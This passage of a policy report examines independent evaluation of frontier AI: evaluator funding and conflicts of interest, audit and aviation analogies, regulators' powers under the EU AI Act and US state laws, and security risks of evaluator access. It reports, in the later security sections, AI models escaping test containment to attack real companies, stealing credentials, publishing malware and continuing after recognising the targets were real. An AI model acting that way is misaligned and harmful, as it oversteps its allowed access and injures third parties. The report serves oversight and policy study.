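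Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR is funded by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", or free use of their models, which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. Free access for testing seems reasonable, because an evaluator who had to pay full price would run fewer tests. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, where they are more like an ordinary donation. It could pay for those tokens, or at least publish their value.

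Another possible conflict involves Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors, according to Gyges, are investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. METR says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but that rule doesn't mention investors.

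Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar ties across the field, with the same investors funding AI companies and charities, the charities funding evaluators, and staff moving between all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that checked oil companies. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that many of these donors support AI evaluation because they think AI is extremely dangerous. They might therefore prefer alarming findings, even if their investments would benefit from reassuring ones, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

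Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges considers this the least important objection, but it may be the hardest to answer. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report supports the objection, because the need for good relations affected METR's judgements even though no company could veto the report. METR has some protection, since throwing it out would embarrass Anthropic after such a public commitment. It would have more under a fixed-term contract that limited the grounds for ending it and gave METR the right to explain publicly why it left.

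Companies can also deliver less than they publicly promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

Gyges's argument is strongest against the comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank can't dismiss. It is a weaker reason to ignore METR's reviews, because a dependent evaluator can still find real errors. Its findings are probably most trustworthy when they criticise the company it depends on.

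### When the audited company pays

Accountants have long faced a more obvious conflict of interest, because companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both sources of income. Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards.

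The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. It also introduced a cooling-off period, under which a firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year. But companies still pay their auditors, so the law reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

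AI evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. METR avoids it, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and sets out a conflict-of-interest policy. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to please a client, but donors can lose interest, and there may not be enough of them to support audits of every major developer.

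The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), tries to limit the damage that payment can do. It argues that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron, but they do less about the hope of future work. An auditor who receives $1 million this year, whatever the result, may still expect another $9 million over the next nine years if the client is happy.

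Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and if it also chose the evaluators, the companies could collectively favour lenient ones. So the fund would need managers whom the companies couldn't appoint or dismiss.

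Companies can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their number of false answers low.

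Rivals have the skills and computing power to test each other's models properly, and they don't need the fee. But a company can gain by making a competitor look bad, or it can test the competitor leniently in the hope of similar treatment. The models were also already public, so the exercise could not have caught a mistake before release.

### The AEF-1 standard

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

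*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. The checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting job or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant.

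One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company in the autumn, yet METR could correctly answer no on the checklist. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's assessment, but a less candid evaluator might have decided that the general disclosure rule didn't cover them. A specific question about job talks would be easy to add to the checklist.

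Adding a question about past jobs would be just as easy, but a long ban based on the answers would exclude many of the people best able to spot a bad test. A 48-month ban applied in December 2026 would cover anyone who had worked at a frontier company at any time since December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. It seems better to require evaluators to disclose their jobs from the past several years and to bar them from evaluating a former employer for a shorter period.

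The rule on control doesn't mention competitors. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Even so, OpenAI might reasonably worry that Goodfire is biased against it, and readers might wonder whether bias affected a critical finding.

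Two American heart associations have a rule that evaluators could adapt. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to a competitor of the company concerned can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator with a similar tie could help collect the evidence and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

Even with better disclosure, an evaluator that hopes the company will invite it back still depends on that company. Someone other than the evaluator has to reduce that dependence by changing who chooses the evaluator and who can end its access.

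### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

In the autumn of 2026 several companies committed to outside assessment under the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai is an interested party, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules. But the worry is reasonable, and Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design.

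If a company can choose any assessor, it can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of ten firms has an independent 20% chance of approving a badly flawed safety argument. A company that approaches all ten has about an 89% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If it has to disclose every firm it approached, readers can see how many turned the argument down.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and disclosure of financial relationships. They propose accrediting auditors in several grades and specialities. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, while the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

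Standards are harder to set for AI audits than for financial ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science can't yet support. Companies rarely make standardised claims that could clearly be shown true or false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If an accreditation body approved particular tests too early, auditors might keep using them after models had learned to pass them.

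But the body could start with rules on independence, record-keeping and disclosure, which don't depend on solving those problems. It could also require auditors to report disagreements. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. The evidence is so hard to interpret that readers would probably learn more from two conflicting opinions with reasons than from one accredited opinion that gives none.

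A company can ignore a published finding even when the evaluator is fully independent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A company could at least agree to state, by a fixed date, which findings it accepts, what it will change and why it rejects the rest. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily after the gpt-oss review. Apollo also proposes building each evaluation around the developer's specific safety claims. This would make an evasive reply easier to spot, because the company would have to say whether it still stood by each claim.

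## Authority: who can compel disclosure and correction

An evaluator can have excellent access and full freedom to publish, and still change nothing. METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, and Anthropic remained free to disagree and carry on. Making a company act on such a finding takes authority, which covers four separate powers:

- demanding documents and answers
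- inspecting the model
- requiring a correction, such as a stronger safeguard
- restricting the model's use or stopping it altogether.

A regulator needs the power to demand documents, or it may never learn that a model is dangerous. It also needs the power to stop a model, or it may be unable to act on what it learns. One way to compare the rules in force in December 2026 is to consider what would happen under each if an outside evaluator concluded that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the developer disagreed.

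### The EU AI Act

On paper, the EU has all four powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use them on developers of general-purpose AI models, mostly through its AI Office. Article 91 of the AI Act covers documents, Article 92 covers inspections (which the Act calls evaluations), and Article 93 covers corrections and restrictions.

| Power | What the Commission may request | When |
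|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer's documentation and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Inspection | Access to the model, including source code | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most advanced models |
| Correction | Measures that reduce a systemic risk | When an inspection has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
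| Restriction | Limits on sale, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" |

Under Article 101, a company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% is about 11 days' turnover, a company might think a very profitable model was worth the fine, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing.

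The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for inspections. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company stop logging what the inspectors do, which would help keep their test questions secret. Developers have rarely offered outsiders this much access voluntarily.

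The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider any ownership or staff they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with one in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but the evaluators who know a company best will often have had such a contract. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

In the test case, events could go like this:

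1. The evaluator publishes its finding or tells the AI Office, which may discuss it with the developer.
2. The Commission asks for the developer's internal risk report. Anthropic would have had to hand over the passage admitting that it had plausibly crossed the threshold, which METR could read only because Anthropic let it.
3. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission inspects the model.
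4. If the inspection raises serious concern, the Commission asks for stronger safeguards or restricts the model.
5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, after giving it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission may take each of these steps but doesn't have to. It also can't require stronger safeguards based on the evaluator's report alone, because the Act makes that power depend on an official inspection. The Act attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, even though that is more drastic.

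The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the Act. An honest disagreement about a threshold might not meet either condition.

The Commission's powers would have been poorly suited to the November dispute. Both sides thought the catastrophic risk was low, so the Commission would have struggled to show serious concern about the models involved. Taking a model off the European market wouldn't have helped much either, because the threshold concerned Anthropic's own research and its staff could still have used the model in California.

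### How a finding reaches the Commission

An evaluator has no right to make the European Commission open a case. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the company can comment before the Commission closes them. An evaluator that doesn't build such products has no equivalent right.

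It can try to persuade the EU's scientific panel instead. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, including Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, whose proposals for outside scrutiny came up earlier. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes.

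After an alert, the Commission may use its powers but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. This gives the panel more influence than a company's advisory board, because it can raise subjects the company would prefer to avoid, and the company must answer under threat of fines. But the panel can't inspect a model or order a correction itself.

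### The first enforcement case

The incidents of summer 2026 are the first real test of these powers. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the search turned up break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other companies. They had happened months before, when a contractor's mistake gave a test environment internet access. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

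In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

A company can only report the incidents it knows about. If the Commission had asked Anthropic about incidents in June, the company could have honestly answered that there were none. To find incidents the company has missed, someone would have to search its logs.

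In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission may also face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

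The answer affects more than these two incidents. If the exemption covers everything a company does with a model before release, the Commission's powers will apply too late to address many of the dangers evaluators worry about most.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues fall short. Private talks can be quicker than a legal case and may get more candid answers. But unless the Commission publishes something afterwards, an evaluator who reported a finding won't know whether anyone followed it up.

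### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models as a normal part of assessing risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions. A company doesn't need an evaluator if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

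Both exemptions are practical because there are few good evaluators and many models are minor updates. But the company is the first to judge whether it qualifies, so a company that underestimates its model could skip the evaluation that would have revealed the mistake.

"Suitable" is also open to interpretation. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Published scores would make it harder for a company to claim that no suitable evaluator was available, or to choose a weak one.

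If the evaluator and the company disagree, the company still makes the decision. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must justify their criteria and report what they did to the AI Office, which gives the regulator a basis for checking the decision.

### California, New York and Illinois

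The American state laws rely much more on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

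Neither law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. In the test case, the evaluator could tell the state that the developer had broken its own framework, much as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state would then have to decide whether to investigate.

California sued OpenAI in November, seeking penalties and an injunction. A state can use an injunction to force a correction, but it first has to convince a judge. If the complaint is right about what OpenAI admitted to the state, California also learned of many more incidents than the public did.

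Illinois's SB 315 "generally tracks" the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* guarantees the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law.

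The word "materials" probably covers test results, risk reports and sign-off records. The audit provisions don't mention access to the model, its weights, the staff or the monitoring systems. An auditor could argue that a test log or a conversation with an engineer was reasonably necessary, and the company could disagree. The company can also make the auditor work on its premises and ban copying documents or taking notes, which could make it hard to compare, for example, hundreds of test logs.

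The auditor mainly judges whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. Suppose a framework says the company's chief scientist decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief scientist decides it hasn't. An auditor who disagrees may still have to report that the company followed its framework. If the framework instead gives a measurable definition of the threshold, the auditor has a much better chance of showing that the company misapplied it.

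The auditor can explain any serious deviation and recommend improvements, but can't require the company to make them. Within 30 days, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. So the company receives the full report first and makes the redactions, which it has to describe and justify as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

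Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public statement that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research would probably have qualified for that exception, because the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The ban is more useful against a company that clearly doesn't believe its own public statements.

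The law's reporting rules wouldn't help much with the test case either, because crossing a threshold is not an incident. Even some serious failures may not count. A loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met any of these definitions.

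Illinois requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to give them monthly updates on those concerns. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An employee who knows about a missing test could help an auditor more than a general right to materials would, because the employee could tell the auditor what to ask for.

### The White House accord

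The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it with the White House in September 2026, and in December agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

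According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to check, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable response to the summer's incidents. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

Missing a deadline carries no penalty, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm to read its policies and write a private memo.

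In the test case, the auditor would tell the company that it had crossed the threshold, and the company could disagree. The board committee might hear about the dispute and side with the auditor, but the published dates do not ensure that anyone outside the company would hear about it.

A voluntary accord still has some value. It took a few months, whereas a law can take years, and it covers several of the most important developers. It also lets journalists simply ask on 1 January whether the developers kept their promises. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't deliver one might face scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive.

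### The consumer regulator and the government testers

The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and can compel companies to produce documents and executives to testify. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

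The FTC could obtain an internal risk report without the developer's permission and question the people who wrote it. In the test case, though, it would ask whether the company had misled consumers, not whether the model was dangerous. A person choosing a chatbot probably doesn't care whether its developer's research is going 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast as before.

Investors may care more, and they can sue over misleading offering documents. This may be one reason Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in its share offering documents, although METR's review had also just come out.

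Government testing institutes have technical experts who can test a model but little power to make a company do anything. The UK AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce. If it found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings. This can work when the developer agrees with the findings or cares what the institute thinks.

The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. However, officials there had recently received requests to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

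A White House might prefer mild findings if it wants American AI companies to succeed, or harsh ones if it is quarrelling with a particular company. Informal reporting doesn't show that anyone has changed a result, but clear rules about who can see and edit a draft would help readers trust the centre in either case.

### Supervisors inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. The comparison fits fairly well for access, because both can talk to staff every day and follow a problem over months. It fits badly for authority, because if bank examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

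METR publishes more of what it finds than bank examiners do. Examiners' findings are usually confidential, so customers may not learn of a problem until the bank is in trouble.

Supervisors may also fail to use their legal power in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had good access and legal authority, and had identified some of the bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but they were too slow to escalate. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix those weaknesses quickly.

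An AI version of bank supervision would therefore need deadlines. If an embedded evaluator and a developer still disagreed about a threshold after, say, 30 days, the dispute could go automatically to a regulator, which would have to give a written decision. The EU might be able to build something like this. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators with "employee-like access", including how to resolve disputes about an evaluation's scope. The Commission can already demand that level of access, but only for a particular inspection.

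### Boeing and delegated safety work

Freedman and Hadfield use aviation to argue for independent checks on AI. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem in an aircraft, it would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. That is true in law, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, which makes aviation a less reassuring example.

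Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. A US House committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. The FAA already had the power to ground the plane, but didn't use it until three days after the second crash.

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA set the standards, chose which work to delegate and issued the final certificate that the plane needed before it could carry passengers. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and neither the EU nor the United States requires them to get a certificate before they release a general-purpose model, so a regulator usually has to build a case after the release.

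The best argument for delegation is that the company's engineers understand the product better than the regulator's do, which is at least as true of AI. But someone who does safety work for the public needs a way to report to the regulator without going through the company. Illinois could strengthen its law by having auditors send the full report directly to the state when they give it to the developer.

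The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". They would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, which goes further than Illinois's check on compliance. Licensing would give a regulator some control over who qualifies. Freedman and Hadfield hope that insurers would also rely on these judgements. In their article, they don't explain what would happen if a verifier rejected a framework and the developer kept using its models.

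### The case against strong public powers

Critics doubt that governments have enough expertise to use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter shared this concern, and wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission was still being criticized for how quickly it was enforcing the Act and how many resources it had committed. An inspector who can see a model's weights but doesn't know how to examine them may slow the company down without making anyone safer.

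Industry also worries about the burden. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objected to an early draft of the code, arguing that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice and that frequent reports would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. The complaint about reports deserves some sympathy, because a small safety team can't test a model and write about it at the same time. The objection to access is weaker, since existing practice was mostly what companies had chosen to allow.

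Governments can hire experts if they try. The UK institute used headhunters, higher pay and faster recruitment to attract staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A regulator can also appoint outside experts for a particular case, as the EU's rules allow. Some checks, such as comparing a public risk report with the internal version, don't require rare skills.

Speed is a harder problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. Five months later, the Commission had not opened a formal case, and OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's powers were only a few days old in early August, so later cases may go faster. But requesting documents, reading them and hearing the company's side will always take time, and a model can change several times meanwhile.

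A regulator could decide some questions before a dispute begins. It could require a developer to state its risk thresholds in advance, and to wait two weeks before releasing a model more widely if an evaluator says the model has exceeded one. If evaluators raised ten such alarms and only one was right, nine safe models would each be delayed by up to two weeks in exchange for one timely warning. That seems worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is minor, such as a chatbot being slightly rude.

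The most serious objection is that control could become too concentrated. A government that can stop a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics, favour a competitor or obtain dangerous capabilities for itself. Dishonest inspectors could do a lot of harm if they had a model's weights and the company did not log their activity. The concerns about the US centre show why people might not want a single official to hold all four powers.

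Leaving these decisions to developers also concentrates control in a few companies whose leaders the public did not elect. It seems better to divide public authority than to do without it. One body could inspect a model and another decide whether to restrict it, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The EU partly divides authority this way, since its scientific panel can issue alerts and its judges can overturn a fine, but the Commission both investigates and decides.

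The objection also applies much more strongly to the power to halt a model than to the power to demand documents. Wrongly halting a model could cost a company billions and deprive millions of people of something useful, while a mistaken demand for a risk report takes up some staff time, as long as the regulator keeps the report secure. A cautious legislature could therefore give regulators broad powers to demand documents now, and attach stricter conditions to halting a model.

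## Protecting secrets while letting outsiders look

Access that helps outsiders find mistakes also lets more people see secrets and sometimes use dangerous tools. Companies therefore have real reasons to hesitate to grant it, and two sets of incidents in 2026 give some idea of how serious the risks are.

### The case against deeper access

The worst outcome would be the theft of a model's weights, which the company could never undo. An evaluator with a few dozen staff probably has weaker security than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a thief might attack the evaluator instead. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If five evaluators each have an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

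Some access reveals secrets even if the weights never leave the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters will learn how to get around them, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Output probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. For example, a model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next tokens from an internal list of only 8,000 numbers. Someone who collects the full scores for slightly more than 8,000 prompts will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the size of the internal list. Knowing that size is far from enough to copy the model, but it might interest a competitor.

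Evaluators who work for several developers also carry knowledge between them. A researcher who learns at one company that an expensive training method failed will still know this when talking to another, and may reveal it without meaning to.

Finally, giving outsiders access takes staff time, because someone has to prepare the special versions, set up secure accounts and answer questions. The few people who can do this well may already be busy securing the model for release. If they are, the company has to delay either the release or the evaluation.

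Charnock and colleagues were fairly optimistic that companies could manage such problems, but they wrote in January 2026, before the year's incidents.

### Two attacks on METR

In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models. According to METR (2026), a researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, and a bug silently switched off its login page. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server for the key, and it revealed it. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because its own tests often use huge amounts of credits, and the developer had provided them free with no spending limit.

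In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, a bug in one of METR's services had exposed a database that contained some outputs from sensitive models. METR took the service down after the tip, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

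These incidents support the objection that evaluators are attractive targets and make ordinary mistakes. They also show why it helps to limit what each person can access. The researcher whose server was hacked had no access to private models or confidential company information, so the attackers couldn't get either from that server. METR's list of the company data it handles includes transcripts and API keys, which a developer can cancel within minutes if they are stolen, but it doesn't mention model weights.

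METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts. It disclosed both incidents voluntarily, and its account is more useful to other evaluators than a general assurance that its security is good.

### When Claude reached the real internet

The incidents Anthropic reported in July involved a different danger, because the harm came from the model under test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in environments built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the public versions' filters and monitoring, although they still had their safety training.

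Three models attacked real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into its systems.
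- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real.

Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, and noted that publishing the package would then be wrong. It rejected that possibility partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them. Its mistaken belief that it was in a test made it behave worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognises a test.

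By Anthropic's account, both it and the outside evaluator were responsible. Neither company had properly checked the connection, and either could have caught the problem by reading more of the logs. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it later searched, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). Two of the three victims hadn't noticed the attacks before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

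Keeping the tests in-house would not have removed this risk, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. The UK AI Security Institute, which has more resources than most evaluators, also reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

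Outside review also helped uncover another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have taken much longer to find the January break-in if nobody had asked for the files.

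Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under stricter rules. Evaluators now have to cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every evaluation, and monitor the model in real time. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and make sure each challenge is solvable, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. In prompts, they should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't.

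These rules seem sensible, and most are a small burden compared with the damage they could prevent. But they make some tests less realistic. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves with a live connection will need a way to stop the model quickly, which is harder than disconnecting it.

### Agreements, reading rooms and company laptops

The most mature protections are legal and physical. A confidentiality agreement lets a company sue an evaluator who leaks, which may deter a respectable organisation but doesn't stop a hacker. Companies in other industries also use document rooms on their own premises, background checks, logs of who opened which file, and accounts that expire automatically.

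Evaluators also need good habits for protecting confidential information, and METR described its own in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the people evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions. They learn that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal something, because listeners can work out the truth by elimination.

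This kind of separation reduces leaks between competitors, but it makes verification harder. A researcher who sees only one company's monitoring system may not realise that it is much worse than everyone else's. It would help if a few senior people could compare companies without passing on technical details.

Evaluators can also work on company laptops in company offices, so confidential files never leave the company's systems. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year and a half later, METR had a team inside Anthropic. This arrangement would make an accident with a personal server much less likely, though the company may be able to see which files the evaluators open and guess what they will criticise.

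None of these measures proves anything about the model. The company must trust the evaluators not to leak, and the evaluators must trust that the company has shown them the right files. Confidentiality can also hide evidence from the public, as when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November findings.

### Testing the inside through an interface

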